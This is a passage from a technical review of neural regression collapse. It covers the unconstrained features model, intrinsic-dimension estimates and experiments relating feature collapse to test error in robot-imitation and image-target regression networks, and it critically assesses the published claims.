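| $c$ | Share of first deviation predicted | Share of second deviation predicted | Summed training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99% | 95% | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 50% | 0.02 |
| 0.09 | 70% | 0% | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 0% | 0% | 1.04 |

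At $c=0.01$, $\sqrt c$ is 0.1, which is a tenth of the first target's standard deviation and half of the second's. For an example that lies 1 above the mean on the first target and 0.2 above it on the second, the network predicts 0.9 and 0.1 above the mean. If the two penalties are equal, the example's features are 0.95 along the first weight vector's direction and 0.32 along the second's. Each target contributes a squared error of 0.01.

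At $c=0.09$, $\sqrt c$ is 0.3, which is larger than the second target's standard deviation. The network predicts 0.7 above the mean for the first target and the mean for the second. The second weight vector is zero, and all the features lie on a line. The error is 0.09 for the first target and 0.04 for the second, which is the second target's entire variance.

The three metrics barely distinguish these cases. NRC1 and NRC2 are zero in both, since a line also lies within a plane. NRC3 is zero at $c=0.01$, and at $c=0.09$ choosing $\gamma$ just below 0.04 makes it arbitrarily small. All three metrics can therefore be low even when a network has stopped predicting one of its targets. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (Dong, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer measure, intrinsic dimension, partly for this reason.

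The result also depends on the units of the targets. Dividing the second target by its standard deviation raises its variance to 1, and at $c=0.09$ the network then predicts 70% of each target's deviation from its mean. After conversion back to the original units, the summed error is 0.094 instead of 0.13. In CARLA 2D, where the variances are very unequal, the model stops predicting steering once $c$ exceeds 0.024 but continues to predict speed until $c$ reaches 209.

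For small $c$, the model predicts that rescaling every target to a variance of 1 lowers the training error if the average variance was below 1, and raises it if the average was above 1. In the 2025 experiments, rescaling lowered the training error on the three robot datasets, where the average variance is below 1, and raised it on CARLA 2D, where the average is about 105.

### Without a penalty

If both penalties are zero, the model can fit every target exactly. Any $W$ with linearly independent rows will do, together with

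$$H=W^+Y+(I-W^+W)Z,$$

where $W^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W$ and $Z$ is an arbitrary matrix. The first term produces the right predictions. The second adds variation in directions perpendicular to all the weight vectors, so it changes the features but not the predictions. Most of these solutions do not satisfy NRC1 or NRC2, and since $W$ is almost arbitrary, NRC3 need not hold either.

As in classification, even a tiny penalty on the features removes this freedom. Dong and colleagues proved that if both penalties shrink to zero in a fixed ratio, the solutions approach one with $Z=0$, which has the smallest features for its $W$. The set of best solutions therefore changes abruptly when the penalties reach zero, which fits the change Andriopoulos and colleagues saw in real networks.

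The theorem for zero penalties shows only that uncollapsed solutions exist. Collapsed ones are equally good, and training may still find them. Dong and colleagues saw this on Relocate, a task in which a simulated robotic hand moves an object. The networks had an NRC1 close to zero without any weight decay. However, NRC1 is easy to satisfy on this task, which has 30 targets and only 39 input coordinates. Features that were a linear function of the input would span at most 39 dimensions, only nine more than NRC1 allows.

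Weight decay reliably causes regression collapse, but other design choices also affect it. Dong and colleagues found that, without weight decay, strong dropout could make the features collapse, while mild dropout (a rate of 0.01 or less) had the opposite effect. They also found that adding layers increased collapse in networks trained with mild weight decay.

### How well the model describes real networks

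Andriopoulos and colleagues also trained networks that penalised the last-layer features and final weights, as the model does, instead of using ordinary weight decay. They removed the final ReLU as well, because the features in the model's solution average to zero, and ReLU features are never negative, so they can average to zero only if they are all zero. These networks showed the same pattern, with weak collapse at very small penalties and strong collapse at larger ones. This was a fairer test of NRC3, because they set $\gamma$ to the known value of $c$ instead of fitting it.

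The theory also predicts that when $c$ is below every eigenvalue, the errors that remain after training are uncorrelated between targets and have variance $c$ for every target. In a network trained on Reacher, a plot of one target's errors against the other's formed a roughly circular cloud, as predicted.

The model predicts the size of the error less accurately. The 2025 paper reports that the model tends to underestimate the training error of networks with ordinary weight decay. One likely reason is that a real network computes its features from the inputs, so they cannot take arbitrary values.

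All these results concern the training data. As in classification, the model's solution does not depend on the inputs, so it implies nothing about generalisation.

Andriopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address the link between collapse and generalisation, and leave it to future research. Their plots show test error falling during training as the features collapse, and they report that test error rose on the small robot datasets without weight decay. But weight decay is a confounder here too, since it can reduce overfitting whether or not the features collapse.

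## Experiments in which collapsed regression models predict worse

Weight decay makes the features of a regression network collapse, but a collapsed network could predict new data better or worse. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Geometric Properties of Neural Multivariate Regression* that collapse "consistently degrades performance". A revised and renamed version, by Dong and colleagues, contains the proof that even a tiny penalty selects collapsed features. It also includes harder tasks, and the results on one of them contradict the word "consistently".

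### The training runs

The main experiments use imitation tasks for five simulated MuJoCo robots. Each task has 20,000 training examples, or 1,000 in a further set of runs. Reacher, Swimmer and Hopper also appeared in the 2024 experiments. The new robots are Halfcheetah, a two-legged runner controlled by six torques, and Ant, a four-legged robot controlled by eight.

Dong and colleagues trained fully connected networks with stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, for 300,000 epochs on the larger datasets and 5 million on the smaller ones. They tried 12 values of weight decay from 0 to 0.03 (for Reacher, 8 values up to 0.003). To study test error, they used networks with three hidden layers, in four widths from 64 to 512 units, which gives 48 networks for most datasets.

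Two more tasks use images with artificial targets. For MNIST, the researchers trained a classifier to over 99% accuracy and randomly projected its 128 last-layer features for each image to 25 numbers, which became the targets. For CIFAR-10, they projected the features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet to 10 numbers. They call the CIFAR-10 targets noisy because the ImageNet network responds to details such as lighting and background, which differ between images of the same kind of object. These targets contain no random error, since each is a fixed function of its image.

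The claim about collapse comes from a plot of test MSE against NRC1, which measures how far the features lie from an $n$-dimensional subspace, where $n$ is the number of targets. In networks with three hidden layers of 256 units, low NRC1 went with high test MSE on all five robots. Dong and colleagues rescaled both quantities to between 0 and 1 within each dataset, so the plot shows the direction of the relationship but not its size.

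### Intrinsic dimension

NRC1 shows whether the features lie close to a flat subspace, but not how they are arranged inside it. Dong and colleagues therefore measured intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the data lie. They call this $\mathrm{ID}_H$ for the last-layer features and $\mathrm{ID}_Y$ for the targets.

Their example compares a circle with a filled cloud. Let $X=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, where $\theta$ is a random angle, and let $Z$ be a Gaussian cloud in the plane with variance ½ in each coordinate. Both have mean zero and the same covariance matrix:

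$$\mathbb E[XX^\top]=\mathbb E[ZZ^\top]=\tfrac12 I .$$

Any measure that depends only on the covariance gives the same value for the circle and the cloud. But the circle has intrinsic dimension 1, because the angle alone locates a point on it, while the cloud has intrinsic dimension 2, because locating a point in it takes two numbers. NRC1 would be zero for a network with two targets if its features had either shape.

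Dong and colleagues estimate the dimension from a finite set of points using a method from *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017). For each point, the method computes the ratio $\mu=r_2/r_1$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances from the point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

Suppose the points have constant density in this neighbourhood and the true dimension is $d$. The volume of a ball of radius $r$ is then proportional to $r^d$. The volume of the ball that reaches to the nearest neighbour and the volume of the shell between the two neighbours are independent and follow the same exponential distribution. The ratio of shell to ball is $\mu^d-1$, and the chance that one such variable is more than $s$ times another is $1/(1+s)$. Setting $s=t^d-1$ gives

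$$P(\mu>t)=t^{-d}.$$

On a curve, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points. On a surface this holds for a quarter of the points, and in ten dimensions for about one in a thousand. The formula doesn't depend on the density. Taking logarithms gives $-\log P(\mu>t)=d\log t$, so one can plot the observed values of $-\log P(\mu>t)$ against $\log t$ and fit a line through the origin, whose slope is $d$.

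The density only has to be constant as far as each point's second neighbour, so the method works on curved surfaces. Facco and colleagues tested it on 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions, and estimated its dimension as 2.01. Outliers can distort the estimate. For a 20-dimensional dataset with heavy tails, the estimate was 6.05, and it rose to 22.16 when they dropped the 10% of points with the largest ratios. The algorithm printed in Dong and colleagues' paper drops only the largest ratio.

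The table gives their estimates for the inputs ($\mathrm{ID}_X$) and the targets. Relocate is the robotic-hand task, and Humanoid is a running figure controlled by 17 torques. In Cheetah-run and Humanoid-walk, the network receives only camera images of the robot.

| Dataset | Examples | Targets ($n$) | $\mathrm{ID}_X$ | $\mathrm{ID}_Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 20,000 | 2 | 3.65 | 1.99 |
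| Swimmer | 20,000 | 2 | 3.98 | 2.00 |
| Hopper | 20,000 | 3 | 4.35 | 2.92 |
| Halfcheetah | 20,000 | 6 | 6.58 | 5.27 |
| Ant | 20,000 | 8 | 7.83 | 7.43 |
| MNIST | 50,000 | 25 | 12.76 | 8.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 27.20 | 9.51 |
| Cheetah-run | 80,000 | 6 | 8.96 | 6.00 |
| Humanoid-walk | 100,000 | 21 | 9.41 | 14.84 |
| Humanoid | 500,000 | 17 | 11.02 | 9.85 |
| Relocate | 500,000 | 30 | 6.90 | 19.82 |

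### Over-compressed and under-compressed networks

In the robot tasks, networks with clearly positive NRC1 had $\mathrm{ID}_H$ above $\mathrm{ID}_Y$, and $\mathrm{ID}_H$ rose with NRC1. When NRC1 was close to zero, $\mathrm{ID}_H$ ranged from around $\mathrm{ID}_Y$ to far below it. Dong and colleagues therefore use $\mathrm{ID}_Y$ as the dividing line.

The paper calls networks with $\mathrm{ID}_H$ below $\mathrm{ID}_Y$ over-compressed. These networks underfit, and the gap between their training error and their error on new data is small only because both errors are high.

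Networks with $\mathrm{ID}_H$ well above $\mathrm{ID}_Y$ are under-compressed. Their training error is low, but their test error depends on the data. With 1,000 robot examples, or with the CIFAR-10 targets, test error was lowest when $\mathrm{ID}_H$ was near $\mathrm{ID}_Y$ and rose on either side. Dong and colleagues attribute the rise above $\mathrm{ID}_Y$ to overfitting, since the network can use its spare dimensions to fit quirks of individual training examples. This agrees with what Andriopoulos and colleagues found in 2024, that removing weight decay raised test error on small robot datasets. With 20,000 robot examples, or with the MNIST targets, however, test error kept falling as $\mathrm{ID}_H$ rose.

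How much data is enough varies by task. On Humanoid, the curve was U-shaped with up to 50,000 examples, and higher dimensions were best only with 100,000 or more. On Cheetah-run, it was U-shaped with 80,000. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that there is no absolute threshold. This makes the scheme hard to refute, because the data can be called sufficient or insufficient after the result is known, so that either shape of curve fits.

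They contrast the pattern with classification, where they think collapse helps. As *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) recounts, Ansuini and colleagues found in 2019 that image classifiers with a lower last-layer dimension had higher test accuracy. When some labels are wrong, the dimension first falls and then rises as the network overfits, much like the right-hand side of the U in regression. But the evidence that collapse itself helps classifiers is weak. The first version of the regression paper listed Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran's critique among theoretical results in favour of collapse, but the latest version drops that citation.

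### Two sweeps in numbers

Dong and colleagues give exact values for two series of networks that differ only in weight decay. The table shows the values for Halfcheetah with 20,000 examples, where $\mathrm{ID}_Y$ is 5.27.

| Weight decay | NRC1 | $\mathrm{ID}_H$ | Test MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.251 | 7.89 | 0.281 |
| 0.00001 | 0.235 | 7.97 | 0.271 |
| 0.0001 | 0.166 | 7.86 | **0.265** |
| 0.0005 | 0.059 | 6.96 | 0.293 |
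| 0.001 | 0.034 | 6.17 | 0.352 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 3.89 | 0.574 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 3.50 | 0.703 |

This series supports the claim. The most collapsed network has 2.7 times the test error of the best one, a difference too large to be due to the random seed. However, over-compression cannot explain all of the rise in test error, because error already rises by 33% between weight decays of 0.0001 and 0.001, where $\mathrm{ID}_H$ is still above $\mathrm{ID}_Y$.

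Cheetah-run gives a different result. The network receives three consecutive camera frames of a running robot and outputs six control commands. Besides test MSE, Dong and colleagues measured the return, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the robot runs when the network controls it, averaged over 100 attempts. The networks in the table trained on 20,000 examples, for which $\mathrm{ID}_Y$ is 6.14.

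| Weight decay | NRC1 | $\mathrm{ID}_H$ | Test MSE | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.645 | 9.79 | 3.352 | 28.9 |
| 0.00001 | 0.665 | 9.85 | 3.241 | 40.1 |
| 0.00005 | 0.673 | 10.04 | 3.093 | 30.8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.648 | 10.00 | 3.001 | 33.0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.021 | 6.43 | 2.377 | 34.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.023 | 5.45 | **2.210** | **55.4** |
| 0.005 | 0.014 | 4.79 | 2.435 | 27.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 3.76 | 2.725 | 14.4 |

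The best network has an NRC1 of 0.023, and its test error is 34% lower than that of the network without weight decay. Each of the four networks with NRC1 near zero has lower test error than any of the four uncollapsed ones. Across the eight networks, the rank correlation between NRC1 and test error is 0.60, so more collapsed networks tend to have lower error. On Halfcheetah, the correlation is −0.86, so they tend to have higher error.

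The claim that collapse consistently harms regression is therefore false for NRC1, the measure it was originally about. Models with an NRC1 of 0.02 to 0.03 predict best on one task, but on the other they predict clearly worse than the best model.

The version of the claim based on intrinsic dimension fits the results better, since test error on Cheetah-run is lowest near $\mathrm{ID}_Y$ and rises on both sides. But the best network's $\mathrm{ID}_H$ of 5.45 is below $\mathrm{ID}_Y$, where the features are supposed to have lost information needed for prediction. Even the network with an $\mathrm{ID}_H$ of 3.76, far below $\mathrm{ID}_Y$, has lower test error than every uncollapsed network. On this task, over-compression evidently raises test error less than overfitting does.

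Collapse looks less beneficial when the networks are compared by return. The most collapsed network has the lowest return, 14.4, and the collapsed and uncollapsed groups both average about 33. Test MSE on recorded steps is an imperfect guide to control because a small error in the commands can lead the robot into positions that the recorded data do not cover.

### Does a missing dimension force an error?

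Dong and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem that no smooth map from a smooth surface $\mathcal M$ of dimension $m$ to a smooth surface $\mathcal N$ of higher dimension $n$ can reach every point of $\mathcal N$. At each point, the map's derivative is a linear function of only $m$ directions, so it cannot cover all $n$ directions in $\mathcal N$. Sard's theorem then implies that the points the map reaches have zero volume in $\mathcal N$.

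In the application, $\mathcal M$ is the surface of the features and $\mathcal N$ is the surface of the targets. When $\mathrm{ID}_H<\mathrm{ID}_Y$, the final layer cannot produce every possible target. Dong and colleagues conclude that such a network has "an unavoidable error".

This is true only in the sense that the error cannot be exactly zero everywhere. A curve misses almost every point of a square, but it can pass arbitrarily close to all of them. If a curve runs back and forth across a square with sides of length 1 in ten evenly spaced lines, no point is further than 0.05 from the nearest line, apart from tiny effects at the turns, and the mean squared distance is $0.1^2/12$, or about 0.0008. The targets' total variance is $1/6$, so predicting the nearest point on the curve would leave only 0.5% of it unexplained. With a hundred lines, it would leave 0.005%.

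The error can also be substantial, depending on the shape of the curve. Suppose the targets form the Gaussian cloud described above, and the features record only each target's direction from the centre, so they lie on a circle. The best linear final layer leaves $1-\pi/4$, or 21%, of the variance unexplained. The features are one-dimensional in both examples, and the theorem applies equally to both, so it sets no minimum error.

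It also has no bearing on training error. The training set is finite, and a smooth curve can pass through any finite number of targets, so one-dimensional features could fit all the training data exactly. Yet the over-compressed networks in these experiments had high training error, which is the result that most needs explaining.

The theorem doesn't limit how steeply the features can change with the input, and adding such a limit would make the argument stronger. To follow the ten-line curve, the features must differ greatly between two inputs whose targets lie just on either side of the midline between two lines. A continuous network has to pass through the features in between, which causes large errors on a thin strip of inputs. If the inputs fill a square and the target is the input itself, a topological argument shows that the error must reach at least 0.5 somewhere. The mean squared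 error can still be tiny if the network is steep enough to make the strip very thin. Networks with strong weight decay have small weights and cannot be very steep, which may be part of the reason they do badly.

Dong and colleagues also suggest that squeezing the features into fewer dimensions makes their surface more curved, and that a linear final layer cannot flatten it. This could explain the training error, but they did not measure the curvature.

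### What the unconstrained features model adds

In the revised paper, Dong and colleagues connect the dividing line to the unconstrained features model. The model's solution starts to drop directions once $c$, the product of the two penalties, exceeds the smallest eigenvalue of the target covariance. Below this threshold, the features are an invertible linear function of the targets, so $\mathrm{ID}_H=\mathrm{ID}_Y$. Above it, $\mathrm{ID}_H$ can fall below $\mathrm{ID}_Y$. They propose that an observed $\mathrm{ID}_H$ below $\mathrm{ID}_Y$ is a sign that training has crossed the threshold.

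In this model, however, crossing this threshold does no special damage. Suppose two uncorrelated targets have variances 1 and 0.04. At $c=0.039$, the solution keeps both directions and has a summed training error of $2c=0.078$. At $c=0.041$, it drops the second direction, and the error is $0.041+0.04=0.081$. The dimension falls from 2 to 1, but the error barely changes, because the penalty had already shrunk the predictions of the second target almost to its mean. Stronger regularisation causes both the error and the loss of dimension, and most of the error comes before the dimension is lost.

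This fits the Halfcheetah series, where test error was already rising above the dividing line. The model fits less well at low weight decay, because it predicts that $\mathrm{ID}_H$ equals $\mathrm{ID}_Y$ for any small positive penalty, but the Halfcheetah networks with weak weight decay had an $\mathrm{ID}_H$ near 7.9.

### How far to trust the estimates

Comparing $\mathrm{ID}_H$ with $\mathrm{ID}_Y$ requires estimates that are accurate, or at least wrong by similar amounts. Dong and colleagues checked theirs with two other methods. The maximum likelihood estimator also uses distances to neighbours, but to more than two. The persistent homology dimension uses the shortest network of lines that connects all the points. The network's total length grows with the number of points at a rate that depends on the dimension. For $N$ points in a square, for example, it grows in proportion to $\sqrt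 N$.

Across the two series, the other estimates of $\mathrm{ID}_H$ differed from the two-neighbour estimate by 0.25 to 0.50 on average and by 1.13 at most. The best Cheetah-run network had an $\mathrm{ID}_H$ below $\mathrm{ID}_Y$ by all three methods. The main pattern therefore doesn't depend on the choice of estimator, but the estimators' agreement doesn't show that they measure the true dimension.

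Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that common estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension of a network's representations. Almost all standard networks are Lipschitz, which means they can magnify distances only by a limited factor. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension therefore cannot rise from one layer to the next, yet published estimates typically rise in the early layers. The estimators are known to underestimate high dimensions, and this result shows that the size of the bias must also differ between layers.

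The regression experiments contain the same contradiction. On Halfcheetah, the uncollapsed networks have an $\mathrm{ID}_H$ of about 7.9, but their inputs have an estimated dimension of 6.58. On Cheetah-run, the figures are about 10.0 and 8.96. At least one estimate in each pair must be wrong. If the bias differs between inputs and features, it may also differ between features and targets. A gap of 0.7, like the one between the best Cheetah-run network's $\mathrm{ID}_H$ and $\mathrm{ID}_Y$, may then mean little.

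Stretching can also distort the estimates. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that multiplying one coordinate of a surface by a large factor reduces the surface's measured dimension to one, although its true dimension is unchanged. A linear final layer could reverse the stretching exactly. A low $\mathrm{ID}_H$ may therefore mean that some directions have become small relative to others, rather than that the features have lost them.

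Noise, by contrast, raises the estimate. Facco and colleagues spread points over a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 points the estimate was 2, but it rose with more points because the neighbours were closer together and the noise mattered more. They recommend repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller samples and looking for a range of sizes over which it stays constant. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to more distant neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise and shows how the estimate changes with scale.

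Dong and colleagues checked the estimate with smaller samples for two networks. It levelled off above about 10,000 points, and they normally use 18,000. But they drew the samples from a set of 20,000, so they showed that the estimate is stable over only a factor of two in sample size. They also cite the shrinking variation between samples as evidence of reliability, but large samples from the same 20,000 points consist mostly of the same points, so their estimates are bound to agree. The datasets of 1,000 examples, which produced many of the U-shaped curves, are far smaller than the size at which the estimate levelled off.

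For Swimmer, the dividing line $\mathrm{ID}_Y$ rose from 1.34 in the first version of the paper to 2.00, the number of targets, in the latest.

Even so, $\mathrm{ID}_H$ detects differences that simpler measures miss. Dong and colleagues compared it with RankMe, which measures how evenly variance is spread over linear directions. Among the four collapsed Cheetah-run networks, RankMe stayed between 3.16 and 3.63, while $\mathrm{ID}_H$ fell from 6.43 to 3.76 and test error varied considerably. Schulte and Rügamer found that dimension estimates across layers closely track a measure similar to RankMe, and suggest interpreting the estimates as measures of how evenly variance is spread. The Cheetah-run results suggest that this interpretation is incomplete for collapsed regression features.

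### Collapse or weight decay?

The experiments are correlational, because Dong and colleagues varied the weight decay and observed both the geometry and the test error. Strong weight decay produces collapse, but it can also raise the error directly by keeping the weights too small to fit the targets. The relationship on Halfcheetah would then look the same even if collapse were harmless.

Their dropout experiments, which used no weight decay, showed the same pattern. On two of the three small datasets, test error followed a U-shaped curve, rising as strong dropout made the features collapse. On the third, Hopper, no network collapsed enough to show this rise. The effect is therefore not peculiar to weight decay, but strong dropout also makes it harder to fit the training data, so the same objection applies.

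On the hardest tasks, the data may explain both the low feature dimension and the high test error. Relocate networks had an $\mathrm{ID}_H$ far below $\mathrm{ID}_Y$ and a large test error even without weight decay, which Dong and colleagues take as a case of over-compression. But the inputs have an estimated dimension of only 6.90, while the targets have 19.82. Schulte and Rügamer's result implies that a Lipschitz network's features cannot have a higher dimension than its inputs. If the estimates are even roughly right, no such network could avoid over-compression, and the controller's actions must vary in ways that the inputs do not determine. Test error would then be high whatever features the network learned. Humanoid-walk has the same mismatch, with 9.41 for the inputs and 14.84 for the targets. Its recordings mix expert and less skilled behaviour, so similar images can come with different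 commands.

All the robot and artificial-target networks also used a single random seed. A trend across 48 networks with different widths and weight decays is unlikely to be an accident, but it doesn't show how much the results for one setting would vary if training were repeated. The returns on Cheetah-run suggest they could vary a lot, since the four uncollapsed networks have nearly the same NRC1 and $\mathrm{ID}_H$ but returns ranging from 28.9 to 40.1. Averaging over 100 attempts reduces the noise from testing a trained network but doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

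A better test would change the dimension of the features and keep the weight decay fixed. *Deep Regression Representation Learning with Topology* (Zhang, Kawaguchi and Yao, 2024) comes closest to this. Zhang and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pushes the features towards the same intrinsic dimension as the targets and a similar shape, with matching clusters and loops. They report better results on artificial data and on estimating age, estimating depth in images and sharpening low-resolution images. Because the term changes both dimension and shape, the improvement can't be attributed to dimension alone.

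Their theory gives a reason to want a low dimension. Under certain assumptions, and if the training targets cover the possible targets densely,

$$\text{test error}\ \le\ \text{training error}+2L\,Q\big(\mathcal H(Z\mid Y)\big),$$

where $\mathcal H(Z\mid Y)$ measures how much the features $Z$ still vary among inputs with the same target $Y$, $Q$ converts this into a distance, and $L$ limits how steeply the final predictor can change. Reducing the features' dimension tends to reduce this variation. Zhang and colleagues add that the dimension should not fall below that of the targets, since the features would then be unable to represent them.

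They therefore agree with Dong and colleagues about over-compression but not about ample clean data, where Dong and colleagues found the lowest error with $\mathrm{ID}_H$ well above $\mathrm{ID}_Y$. The bound is consistent with that result because it includes variation in every direction, even those that a linear final layer ignores, so a network can predict well when the bound's right-hand side is large.

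Collapse also need not lead to over-compression, as Rangamani and Unal report collapsed networks that learn the intrinsic dimension of their targets.

### Choosing a model by its dimension

Dong and colleagues propose comparing $\mathrm{ID}_H$ with $\mathrm{ID}_Y$ to choose and adjust models. They suggest weakening the regularisation or changing the architecture to raise $\mathrm{ID}_H$ if it is too low, and lowering it if it is well above $\mathrm{ID}_Y$ and the data are scarce or noisy. The comparison needs no held-out targets. On Cheetah-run it does better than RankMe, which chooses the highest rank and would therefore select an uncollapsed network. The two networks with $\mathrm{ID}_H$ closest to $\mathrm{ID}_Y$ have the two lowest test errors.

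But the network closest to $\mathrm{ID}_Y$ is not the best. By all three estimators, the closest is the one with a weight decay of 0.0005, which has a return of 34.3, while its neighbour has 55.4. On Halfcheetah, the closest network has a test error of 0.352, a third higher than the lowest. Preferring a high dimension, as advised for ample clean data, works much better there and gives an error of 0.271. Following that advice would require knowing beforehand that 20,000 examples are ample for Halfcheetah but not for Cheetah-run.

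Measuring the error on a few thousand held-out examples avoids this problem, and would identify the best network in both series, including the one with the highest return on Cheetah-run. Intrinsic dimension would be more useful if held-out targets were unavailable, or if it predicted return better than test error does, but a single series of eight networks is too little evidence to show that it does.

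## Evidence the other way in regression, and why the question is open

Rangamani and Unal view regression collapse more favourably than Dong and colleagues do. They argue that collapsed networks generalise to new data because the features keep what is needed to predict the targets and discard everything else. They looked for collapse in every layer of the network, not only the last.

### Four conditions for any layer

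They define a layer as collapsed if its features and weights contain only information about the targets. They test this with four measurements. As before, $n$ is the number of targets.

| Condition | Measurement | Value under collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Noise suppression | Share of the features' variance outside their first $n$ principal components | Near 0 |
| Signal–target alignment | Centred kernel alignment (CKA) between features and targets | Near 1 |
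| Feature–weight alignment | Average cosine of the angles between the features' main $n$ directions and those of the weights that act on them | Near 1 |
| Linear predictability | Training error of the best linear prediction of the targets from the layer's features | Close to the whole network's training error |

CKA is the cosine between two tables of similarities. One table holds the inner product of the features for every pair of examples, and the other holds the inner product of their targets. CKA does not change if we rotate the features or rescale them all by the same factor.

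The experiments used Swimmer, Reacher, Hopper, CARLA 2D, UTKFace and a new dataset, SGEMM, which records how long a graphics chip takes to multiply matrices under 240,000 settings. The fully connected networks had eight layers. In every dataset, several layers near the output had collapsed, and the other three conditions also held from the first low-noise layer onwards.

These conditions do not rule out over-compression. In the earlier example of two uncorrelated targets with variances 1 and 0.04, a penalty of $c=0.01$ in the unconstrained features model (UFM) keeps both targets, while $c=0.09$ drops the second. CKA is slightly higher for the network that has lost a target (0.999, compared with 0.998), and the noise share is zero in both. Linear predictability also holds, because it compares a layer with the network's own error, however large that is.

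Rangamani and Unal prove that noise suppression and signal–target alignment together imply linear predictability. But the proof assumes that the features' variance is spread evenly over the $n$ directions, which excludes this example. It also bounds the error of predicting the features from the targets, not the targets from the features. If the features encode only the first target, the targets predict them perfectly, but the features contain no information about the second target.

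### Recovering the true rank of the targets

Their main argument for generalisation concerns low-rank targets, which vary in fewer independent directions than there are targets. SGEMM has four targets, all timings of the same computation, so they should have a rank of about 1. A second, artificial dataset has 20 random inputs and ten targets. A random network with only two units in each hidden layer generates the targets, so they have rank 2.

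In the collapsed layers, the features occupied about one dimension on SGEMM and two on the artificial data, where collapse in the usual sense would allow four and ten. The weights also lined up with these few directions and were nearly perpendicular to the rest of the features' variation. Rangamani and Unal conclude that this indicates "feature learning instead of memorization".

The conclusion does not follow, because a network could recover the rank by memorising. Shuffling the targets among the training examples destroys their relation to the inputs but leaves their covariance matrix, and therefore its rank, unchanged. In the UFM, the features of the optimal solution are a linear function of the targets, so a network flexible enough to fit the shuffled targets should end up with features of the same rank, yet it would be useless on new inputs. This is the regression version of the random-label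 experiment in classification, and Rangamani and Unal do not report running it.

The result counts against the idea that collapse always removes too much, because these networks discarded eight of the ten available dimensions and kept the two that mattered. However, the paper uses "intrinsic dimension" to mean linear rank, which cannot detect the curved, lower-dimensional features that concerned Dong and colleagues.

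### Small gaps between training and test loss

Rangamani and Unal also plot the training and test loss of their collapsed models. The two losses are close on all six real datasets, and they take this as evidence that collapse promotes generalisation.

A network with a small gap between training and test error can still have a large test error, as Dong and colleagues' over-compressed networks do. A model with a training error of 0.02 and a test error of 0.10 has a much larger gap than one with errors of 0.30 and 0.31, but it is clearly the better model.

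The timing also makes a causal claim harder to support. In these plots, collapse starts only after both losses have settled, so it cannot have produced the low test loss. At most it could have helped keep the loss low.

In Rangamani and Unal's experiments on CARLA 2D, networks with too little weight decay to collapse still had low training and test losses, so collapse was not necessary for good predictions. They do not compare these test losses with that of the collapsed network. On artificial data, a weight decay of 0.001 produced features with little noise and good alignment with the weights, but both training and test losses were higher than with weaker weight decay. This agrees with Dong and colleagues' account of over-compressed networks.

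The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A collapsed network can predict new data reasonably well and still do worse than an uncollapsed one. The papers also differ in the amount of data, with Rangamani and Unal using only 1,000 to 5,000 examples for the robot tasks. With 1,000 examples, Dong and colleagues also found that moderately compressed features predicted best. Their clearest evidence that collapse hurts prediction comes from datasets of 20,000 examples.

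### Joint and separate models

In a second paper, from 2025, Andriopoulos and colleagues compare using one network to predict all the targets with using a separate network for each. In the UFM with equal penalties, the joint model's training error is never higher than the total for the separate models.

The advantage comes from correlated targets. Suppose two targets each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their covariance matrix has eigenvalue 1.9 in the direction of their sum and 0.1 in the direction of their difference. At $c=0.5$, the joint model keeps the sum, with an error of 0.5, and drops the difference, which adds 0.1, for a total of 0.6. The separate models each have an error of 0.5, for a total of 1.0. The joint model fits the data better even though it has dropped a dimension, so a missing dimension is not a reliable sign of a poor fit.

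In experiments on Reacher, Swimmer, Hopper and CARLA 2D, the joint network had lower training error at every weight decay from 0.00001 to 0.1. The UFM predicts no difference when targets are uncorrelated, and the correlations in Reacher and CARLA 2D are only about −0.009 and −0.006, so something outside the model must account for the advantage in those two cases. One possibility is that the same weight decay amounts to a different effective penalty when a single network fits several targets.

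Rangamani and Unal cite this work as support for the idea that training on several targets reveals how they are related. The work may support this idea, but its theory and experiments concern training error, and Andriopoulos and colleagues leave generalisation to future research.

### Whitening the targets

The same paper studies whitening, which transforms the targets so that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. After training, one reverses the transformation to get predictions in the original units. The UFM then gives

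$$\text{training MSE}=\min(c,1)\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i ,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the original covariance matrix. Since every direction now has the same variance, the penalty removes either all of them or none.

This matters a lot in CARLA 2D, where the variance is roughly 209 for speed and 0.024 for steering angle. The table gives the model's training errors at $c=0.1$.

| Targets | Speed error | Steering error | Sum |
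|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.124 |
| Whitened | 20.9 | 0.0024 | 20.9 |

With the original targets, the network does not predict steering at all. Whitening reduces the steering error tenfold but makes the summed error about 170 times larger, so the network that fails to predict steering looks far better on summed error. A study that reports only test MSE could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about whether collapse did any harm.

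### Ordered categories

Ordinal regression lies between classification and regression. The targets are ordered grades, such as mild, moderate and severe. Ma, Obuchi and Tanaka analysed this case with the UFM in *Neural Collapse in Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression* (2025). In a cumulative link model, the final layer computes a single score $z$, and thresholds $b_1<b_2<\dots$ divide the scores into grades:

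$$P(\text{grade}\le k)=F(b_k-z),$$

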